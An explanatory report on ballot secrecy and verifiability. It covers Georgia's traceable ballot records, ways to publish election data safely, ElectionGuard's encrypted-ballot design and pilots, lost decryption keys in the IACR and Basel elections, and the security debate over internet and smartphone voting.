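The same flaw that officials could reasonably leave for a later budget in 2022 had therefore become urgent. Delay also does lasting harm, because a county can replace its software but can't recall files that people have already downloaded, and those files will keep exposing voters for as long as copies exist.

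### How reliable are the matches?

Gabriel Sterling, of the Georgia secretary of state's office, says that pairing a voter with a ballot still involves a fair amount of guessing. A commenter on Springer's article argues that because people take different amounts of time to vote, and some leave without casting a ballot, one error could throw off many of the matches after it. The commenter also argues that nobody can check the matches without exposing real voters, and that an exposed voter could deny that the ballot was theirs.

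At least one match has been confirmed. Alexander Glover, a law student, gave written consent for a stranger to try to identify his ballot from the May primary. In *Officials must rebuild public confidence in electoral procedures*, Glover (2026) writes that the stranger correctly named every candidate he had voted for. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since someone who guessed each contest correctly 70 percent of the time would get ten in a row right less than 3 percent of the time. But one volunteer isn't enough to show how often the matches are wrong. A proper test would need many consenting voters, chosen before anyone knew the results.

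Uncertainty about who cast a ballot protects voters less than the objection implies. A vote buyer can tolerate some mistakes, and an employer who wants to punish opponents may not care about a few wrong names. People may also change how they vote if they merely believe somebody can see their ballots.

Sterling also argues that mail ballots are an easier way to buy or coerce votes. This is probably true within a single household, where one person can watch another fill in the ballot. The argument is less persuasive for published records, which someone can search long after the election for thousands of people they have never met.

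Revealing how someone voted is a felony in Georgia, and Sara Tindall Ghazal, a member of the State Election Board, considers that a deterrent. The law may deter people from publishing names, but it is less likely to stop someone who uses the information secretly, because officials cannot detect when somebody has analysed a public file.

### Georgia limits what it releases

In July 2026 the secretary of state's office told counties to remove some of the data that Springer had used. Brumback (2026), in *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*, reports that the office also told counties to forward requests for certain records to it, so that it could black out the revealing parts and withhold some documents entirely. The office was working with a vendor to scramble the records again before releasing them. Sterling said the instructions should make matching impossible.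 Just before the November election, the state told Gibson that it would not release all of its election data.

In August the State Election Board rejected a proposal by one member, Salleigh Grubbs, to require the software update by mid-September, partly because some members doubted they had the authority. The argument had also become tied to the dispute over touchscreens. When Grubbs proposed a secrecy rule in July, the board's Republican chairman, John Fervier, called it part of "a larger agenda to get to hand-marked paper ballots", according to WABE's *Fight over Georgia voting system escalates ahead of November elections*.

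Limiting the data reverses part of an earlier reform. A Georgia law had let anyone get ballot images through a simple records request, according to AllOnGeorgia's *Raffensperger Says SB 202 Gives Secretary of State More Authority*. Outsiders who had both the images and the cast-vote records could compare them to look for miscounts in any contest. If the state withholds either file, or removes the labels that connect them, only officials and their contractors can make that comparison.

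Losing public access to the files matters less in contests covered by Georgia's risk-limiting audit. The audit compares hand counts with batch totals, so the public can follow it without seeing any individual record. Electronic records are also weak evidence when there may have been a deliberate attack, whoever holds them. The loss matters more in the hundreds of local contests that the audit doesn't cover, where the files were the only evidence an outsider could examine.

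Insiders also still have the files that are withheld from the public. On November 13, Marks, Dufort and Aileen Nakamura sued to stop VotingWorks, which helps run the state's audit, from accepting traceable records from counties. VotingWorks says it removes an identifier before the files reach its server, but the plaintiffs say this often isn't enough. They also say the state's guidance is not binding and conflicts with rules that require counties to release the records. Dufort and Nakamura want to check the November results themselves, so they are asking for records that are both public and untraceable.

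The secret ballot was partly meant to keep the government from learning how people voted, so official access to ballot data is itself a problem. The suspended court order in Fulton County would give the State Election Board unredacted records from 2020. Georgia's scanners ran the same software then, so those records probably have the same flaw, and the county's fear for ballot secrecy is reasonable.

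### Ways to publish without exposing voters

Springer recommends installing Dominion's update, which is the obvious first step. But the update would protect only future elections, and outsiders have not confirmed that it works. Crimmins and colleagues could not examine the new software, and they noticed that its manual still advised officials to remove a label before sharing records. No one keeps a national list of which places have installed the update.

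Until then, officials can clean the files before release. The researchers offer a free tool that replaces each label with a new random one and sorts the records by the new labels. An image and its record get the same new label, so outsiders can still compare them. Offices that clean the files by hand can easily make mistakes, as San Francisco's experience shows. Even after cleaning, the original files remain in the office, where an insider or a thief could use them.

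A better design would never store the order in which ballots were cast. In a comment on Springer's article, the voting-security researcher David Jefferson proposes that scanners sort the records by the votes on them. The same set of ballots would then always produce the same list, so there would be no shuffle to reverse. VotingWorks' *Preserving Voter Privacy* describes a practical difficulty for manufacturers. A scanner should save each record immediately in case it breaks down, but saving records one by one can leave a trace of their order.

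Marks suggested a remedy that needs no new software. Voters would put their ballots into locked boxes, and workers would mix them and scan them at a central office. Lutz (2022), in *The "DVSorder" Dominion Ballot Numbering Vulnerability*, likewise notes that the flaw does not affect ballots scanned centrally, as long as nobody sorts them back into voting order. But the polling place would no longer print a poll tape when voting ends, so witnesses would lose their early copy of the totals, and the ballots would travel before anyone had counted them.

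None of these measures helps voters in very small groups, so officials have to publish less detail to protect them. Florida, Nevada and New Mexico set minimum group sizes of five, ten or thirty votes, depending on the state, and Germany merges precincts with fewer than 50. In Maricopa, hiding details for groups of five or fewer would have prevented 65 percent of the exposures. Preventing all of them would have required a threshold of 31, which would also have hidden details for more than 11,000 voters who were not exposed.

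Merging small groups is better for verification than blacking out their votes, because outsiders can still check that the merged figures add up to the reported total. Kuriwaki and colleagues suggest reporting provisional ballots as ordinary in-person votes, which would keep many votes from being exposed, with little downside. North Carolina instead adds random amounts to some of its published figures. The state warns that the candidate who leads in those figures may not be the certified winner, so they cannot be used to check a close contest.

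Officials can also choose audits that require no public file of ballots, such as ballot polling, which leaves almost every voter's choices unpublished. But in a close race, ballot polling requires checking far more ballots than an audit that uses cast-vote records, so a county might prefer to keep the records and protect them.

In that case officials could publish a separate hash of each record, with secret random data mixed in so that nobody could guess the votes, and reveal only the records that the auditors draw. Outsiders could confirm that nobody had changed those records after the draw, but not that the hidden records add up to the announced totals. Encrypted ballots are meant to solve that problem.

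## Cryptographic verification and internet voting

Officials who publish only a hash of each ballot record can't show outsiders that the hidden records add up to the announced totals. Encrypted ballots avoid this problem because anyone can combine them into an encrypted total, which officials can then decrypt without decrypting any voter's ballot.

Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-end verifiability*, reach this idea by way of simpler designs that fail. Posting every vote under the voter's name would end ballot secrecy. Replacing the names with code numbers gives only partial protection, because voters can still reveal their numbers. A dishonest office could also give one number to several people who are likely to vote alike, so that they all unknowingly check the same entry. Encrypting the votes solves the secrecy problem but makes the count harder to check. An election is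 end-to-end verifiable if people can nevertheless check three things:

- *Cast as intended*: voters can get convincing evidence that their encrypted votes contain the choices they made.
- *Recorded as cast*: voters can find exactly the same encrypted votes on a public list.
- *Tallied as recorded*: anyone can confirm that the announced totals match the votes on the list.

### How ElectionGuard works

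ElectionGuard is free software, begun by Microsoft in 2018, that manufacturers can build into their voting equipment. Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues (2024), in *ElectionGuard*, recommend running it alongside the ordinary count rather than in place of it. With paper ballots and a polling-place scanner, it works as follows:

1. Before the election, several people called guardians jointly create a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt votes. Each guardian keeps a share of the secret key that decrypts them.
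2. A voter marks a paper ballot and feeds it into the scanner. The scanner shows the choices it read, encrypts them and prints a confirmation code, which is a hash of the encrypted ballot.
3. The voter either casts the ballot or challenges the scanner. After a challenge, the scanner must reveal what it encrypted. That ballot no longer counts, and the voter marks a new one.
4. When voting ends, officials publish all the encrypted ballots, and voters can look up their codes.
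5. The guardians decrypt the totals, but none of the ballots that voters cast, and publish a proof that they did so correctly.

The printed code commits the scanner to an encrypted ballot before the voter reveals whether they will challenge it. A scanner that has encrypted a vote for the wrong candidate can't substitute a correct encryption afterwards, because the code would no longer match. The code also reveals nothing about the vote, so a voter can't use it to prove to a vote buyer how they voted.

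The totals come from a property of ElGamal encryption, a method from the 1980s. Let *g* be a public number, *s* the secret key and *K* = *g*ˢ the public key. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed prime number of 4,096 bits. For each candidate, the scanner encrypts *v* = 1 if the voter chose that candidate and *v* = 0 otherwise. It picks a random number *r* and computes the pair

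(*g*^*r*, *K*^(*r* + *v*)).

The random number makes two encryptions of the same vote look different. Multiplying powers of the same base adds their exponents, so multiplying together all the pairs for one candidate gives (*g*^*R*, *K*^(*R* + *t*)), where *R* is the sum of the random numbers and *t* is the candidate's total. The guardians use their shares of *s* to raise *g*^*R* to the power *s*, which gives *K*^*R*. Dividing *K*^(*R* + *t*) by *K*^*R* leaves *K*^*t*. A computer can quickly find *t* from this because *t* can't be larger than the number of votes cast. The guardians never have to put the whole secret key together.

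A dishonest scanner might encrypt 1,000 instead of 1. To prevent this, the system requires the scanner to attach a zero-knowledge proof to each encrypted number, which shows that the number is 0 or 1 without revealing which. Anyone may write a program to check these proofs, and the project's website links to six independent ones. Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues argue that people can ignore a program that merely reports an error, because a sound program would identify a specific fault that others could confirm.

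Simple addition usually doesn't work for ranked ballots, so officials can use a verifiable shuffle, in which computers mix the encrypted ballots and prove that they changed none of them before decrypting them. ElectionGuard can also protect secrecy in a ballot-comparison audit. Officials publish encrypted records, prove that the records match the totals, and decrypt only the ones that auditors draw.

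ElectionGuard can be software-independent, meaning that an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the winner. A challenge may expose faulty encryption, a voter may notice a missing ballot, and a false total fails the cryptographic proof. These checks only detect a wrong outcome, but officials can correct it from the paper ballots if those have been kept safe. The proof also does not show that eligible people cast the ballots, so observers still have to compare the number of ballots with the list of people who voted.

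### The pilots

Voters in Fulton, Wisconsin, first used ElectionGuard in a public election in 2020. Poll workers also counted the ballots by hand in about 15 minutes, and Microsoft (2020) reports that their count matched both electronic counts. One poll worker who had voted looked up his own verification code on his phone.

In November 2022, voters in Preston, Idaho, could use an ElectionGuard scanner or put their ballots in an ordinary box. By ElectionGuard's own account, 40 percent chose the scanner. Two guardians held the keys, and MITRE wrote an independent program to check the results. The hand count remained the official result. The scanner did not lengthen voting times or cause extra queues. The Center for Civic Design (2024) calls this a small trial and compares it with a city election in College Park, Maryland, in November 2023.

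These pilots are good evidence that the software works in a real polling place, but the elections were tiny and had no known attackers. Dark Reading's *Open Source Tool Allows Voters to Verify Election Results* reported that ElectionGuard would not be used in the 2024 presidential election.

Public understanding may be a bigger obstacle than the engineering. Quesenbery, who worked on the pilots, told a federal advisory committee that explaining the cryptography to voters made matters worse (*Innovation in elections*, 2025). Most people can follow a hand count, but they would have to rely on experts to judge whether a zero-knowledge proof is sound, though they could choose those experts, including ones their own party hires.

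### How many voters have to challenge?

Only a few voters need to challenge a machine, but it must not be able to predict which ones. Suppose 100,000 people vote and faulty scanners encrypt the wrong choice on 0.5 percent of ballots, enough to reverse a one-point margin in the encrypted count. Voters who challenge 500 ballots at random have about a 92 percent chance of catching at least one bad encryption, but only a 39 percent chance if they challenge 100. If nobody challenges a machine, every proof about the encrypted list could be valid even though the list is wrong.

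Election offices can also weaken the check by trying to simplify it. Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues report that some users of the software wanted voters to announce in advance that they would challenge, which would let a compromised machine work correctly for those voters. Others wanted to remove the challenge. The software would still print codes and publish proofs, so the election might look verifiable when it was not.

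Looking up codes takes less effort, and ElectionGuard can make lookups more useful by calculating each ballot's code partly from the previous one. Altering one ballot then changes every later code from that scanner, and any voter who looks up one of those codes might notice.

Officials also need a way to judge complaints. If a challenge reveals a vote for Bob and the voter says she chose Alice, officials can settle the dispute by checking her cancelled paper ballot, as long as she marked it by hand and poll workers kept it. Someone who can't find a code on the public list may have a real grievance or a forged slip. Some systems print a digital signature on each slip to make forgery difficult, but a rigged machine could print invalid signatures for the votes it will discard, so voters need to check the signature before they leave.

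### Votes that nobody could open

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, elects its officers online with a system called Helios. In its 2025 election, three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and decrypting the result required all three parts. One trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his part. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement quoted by Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. According to heise online's *WTF*, members had spent a month voting for seven posts and had to vote again.

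Turner reported for the technology site Digit that for the rerun, the association required any two of the three key shares, wrote clearer procedures and replaced Yung, who had resigned. If each trustee independently has a 2 percent chance of losing a key, the result would be unreadable about 6 percent of the time when all three keys are required, but only about 0.1 percent of the time when two are. However, requiring two also lets two dishonest trustees read individual votes, which previously would have taken three.

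The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt had a more serious failure in the national referendums of March 8, 2026. About 10,300 of its citizens living abroad could vote online, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). The official result, Canton of Basel-Stadt's *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (2026), notes that 2,048 electronic votes were unreadable and did not count.

The Canton of Neuchâtel's *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026), a review by several cantons, explains that opening the votes takes two passwords, one held by the canton's administrators and the other by its electoral commission. Staff store each password on three USB sticks, which erase themselves after ten wrong PINs. On March 5, Basel reported that it might have lost access to the administrators' password. A canton spokesman said staff had tried three sticks with the correct code and none worked.

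Three backups help much less if one event can disable them all. In the cantons that wrote the review, the administrators' three sticks are in one safe. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), by a researcher who has found flaws in the Swiss voting software, suggests that somebody with access deliberately entered wrong PINs. This is speculation. A shared manufacturing defect or a mistake in preparing the sticks could also make them fail together. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation on an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. In June the cantons were still waiting for the findings of a separate external inquiry.

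The cantons now also keep a copy of the administrators' password on an offline computer in a safe. The extra copy makes the password easier to steal, though a thief would still need the commission's password.

The lost votes did not change any result, according to Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted*. But Christine D'Souza, a former Basel politician living in France, said the canton had told voters too late for them to vote another way. In both elections, no one could decrypt the votes, including the people who were supposed to count them. If voters had also cast paper ballots, officials could have counted those. This is a strong reason to use encrypted ballots in addition to paper ones.

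### What protects the count, and what protects secrecy

A flaw in the cryptography can expose votes without allowing anyone to change the result. The table separates the main assumptions behind ElectionGuard.

| Assumption | What it protects |
|---|---|
| Enough voters challenge unpredictably and look up their codes | Integrity |
| Everyone sees the same published record | Integrity |
| Nobody can produce two different ballots with the same hash | Integrity |
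| Too few guardians conspire to decrypt individual ballots | Secrecy |
| Nobody can break ElGamal encryption | Secrecy |
| The scanner does not leak the votes it reads | Secrecy |

Even if all the guardians conspired with the election administrator, they could not fake the proof of a total. Someone who broke ElGamal encryption could read the published ballots, but a false total would still fail the check.

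The secrecy assumptions also have to hold for much longer. Once the public has checked a result and the losers have accepted it, a later break in the cryptography can't change who took office. But anyone can copy a public list of encrypted ballots and keep it for decades. A large quantum computer could break ElGamal, and a mathematical discovery might too. If officials had posted the encrypted votes beside the voters' names, such a break would expose everyone's vote. Polling-place ballots without names are safer, although a confirmation slip that a voter kept could still link that voter to the ballot.

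AI has made such a discovery somewhat more likely. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in "Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude" that its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

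Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did not affect any voting system in use. ElectionGuard, Helios and the Swiss system encrypt votes with ElGamal, which relies on different mathematics, so the attack is not evidence that their votes can be read today. It is a reason not to assume that encryption will keep a vote secret for a lifetime because it has survived expert scrutiny. Officials can reduce the risk by publishing encrypted ballots without voters' names and by planning to replace ElGamal.

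### Why phones are a harder problem than scanners

Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues do not recommend ElectionGuard for internet voting in public elections. In January 2026, 21 computer scientists, including Rivest, Stark, Halderman and Appel, went further, writing in a joint statement that no known or foreseeable technology can make internet voting secure. Princeton CITP explains that malicious software could change votes on the voter's phone, on the server that receives them, or in the county office that prints them for counting.

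End-to-end verification is most useful against tampering on the server, because voters can look for their encrypted votes on the public list. It is much less useful against a hacked phone, which can display one choice and encrypt another. If the checking app is on the same phone, it can also show a false result.

Suppose 200,000 people vote by phone in a tied race, and an attacker controls 4,000 of the phones, or 2 percent. About 2,000 of those phones' owners choose the candidate the attacker opposes. Switching their votes gives the other candidate a lead of about 4,000 votes, or two percentage points. If one in twenty of the affected voters checks on a second, clean device, officials will receive about 100 complaints. None of those voters can prove what they chose, and an attacker could use AI to add thousands of false complaints.

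Hand-marked paper ballots avoid this problem. Officials also own the scanners and can examine them afterwards, but they can't inspect voters' phones without invading the owners' privacy. Voters use their phones for everything else and keep them connected to the internet all day, so attackers can reach them from any country. The variety of operating systems on phones and computers offers less protection now that AI can do much of the work of attacking each one.

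### VoteSecure

Bradley Tusk, a venture capitalist who funds efforts to bring voting to smartphones, says the security problem is close to being solved. In November 2025 his Mobile Voting Foundation announced VoteSecure, open-source software from the company Free & Fair. It is a cryptographic core that a manufacturer could build on, not a complete voting system.

Appel replied in *Mobile Voting Project's vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* (CITP Blog, 2025) that few voters would carry out the check, since few read even a paper printout. He also argued that officials could do nothing with complaints they could not verify, and that malware could corrupt the voting and checking apps together. Free & Fair, in its own threat analysis, put hacked phones and disputed votes outside the scope of its design.

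Tusk replied that voters could enter a code on a different device to see a copy of their ballot, and that each jurisdiction could choose its own way of settling disputes. He said Appel was right about the risk of malware, but that it exists whenever people go online. He argued that polling places and postal ballots also fail, so it makes no sense to hold mobile voting to "this absolute standard of perfection".

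His comparison is fair for ordinary breakdowns, since a lost crate of mail ballots also deprives people of their votes. But somebody can usually find out that the crate is missing and how many ballots it held, whereas a phone attack could alter votes in every county and leave no record of what the voters wanted. Letting jurisdictions choose how to settle disputes doesn't help, because nobody has yet devised a method that works for votes cast on a hacked phone.

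VoteSecure's check is easier to understand than ElectionGuard's challenge because voters can check the ballot they actually cast, but this may also let them prove how they voted. The January statement warned that a voter could install software on the second device to extract this proof, which would allow automated vote buying. It also cited a newly discovered flaw, reported by Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira, that would let an attacker steal votes. Free & Fair said it shared many of its critics' goals but disagreed about what is achievable when people vote unsupervised.

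*MERGE* (2024) proposes a system for people who vote in person at remote locations, such as military bases. Their votes are encrypted with ElectionGuard and sent over the internet, while paper ballots follow by post and provide the evidence. In *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (2024), Appel and Stark found some of its ideas sound but objected that the reported winner would still depend on votes sent over the internet, unless officials counted all the paper. Making the paper an effective check would require large changes to American election law and practice. For example, an audit would have to wait for late ballots and account for any that never arrived.

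### The case for voting online

Supporters' best argument for internet voting is that it helps people who have difficulty voting on paper. After Basel suspended its trial until the end of 2026, a motion in the cantonal parliament, Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Anzug betreffend Abstimmungsmöglichkeiten für Menschen mit einer Behinderung und Auslandsschweizer Stimmberechtigte* (2026), pointed out that people with visual impairments could no longer vote independently. Citizens abroad would again depend on ballot papers that may arrive too late. These losses are certain, while nobody has shown that an attacker changed a Swiss vote.

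Switzerland's system also handles hacked phones better than most. Voters receive a sheet of secret codes by post. After they vote, the system returns a code for each choice, and they compare these with the sheet. Malware that switched a vote would not have the right code to display. This protection depends on voters comparing the codes and printers keeping them secret. The sheet also has to arrive on time, so the system removes only the return half of the postal delay.

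Estonia has offered internet voting nationwide since 2005, and slightly more than half the votes in its 2023 parliamentary election were cast online. One signer of the January statement, replying to a reader, acknowledged Estonia's long experience resisting Russian cyberattacks. But its system relies on honest card issuers and election authorities, and on national identity cards with built-in cryptography, which the United States lacks. The signer added that the system remains vulnerable to attacks on voters' own devices. Two decades without a known theft is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that the system can withstand attackers who have only recently gained AI, or that no undetectable thefts have occurred.

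Voters can get some of the benefits without sending their votes online. Election offices can email blank ballots to voters abroad, who print them, mark them and post them back. Blind voters can fill in a ballot at home with software much like a BMD's, but checking the printout is as hard for them as it is with a BMD.

The remaining group may be small enough for the risk to be tolerable. The Swiss Federal Chancellery notes that federal licences limit online voting to part of the electorate. Switching all 2,048 of Basel's online votes would have moved the margin by at most 4,096 votes. Before the failure, the canton had planned to let residents of Switzerland vote online too, which would have raised that maximum by two votes for each additional online voter.
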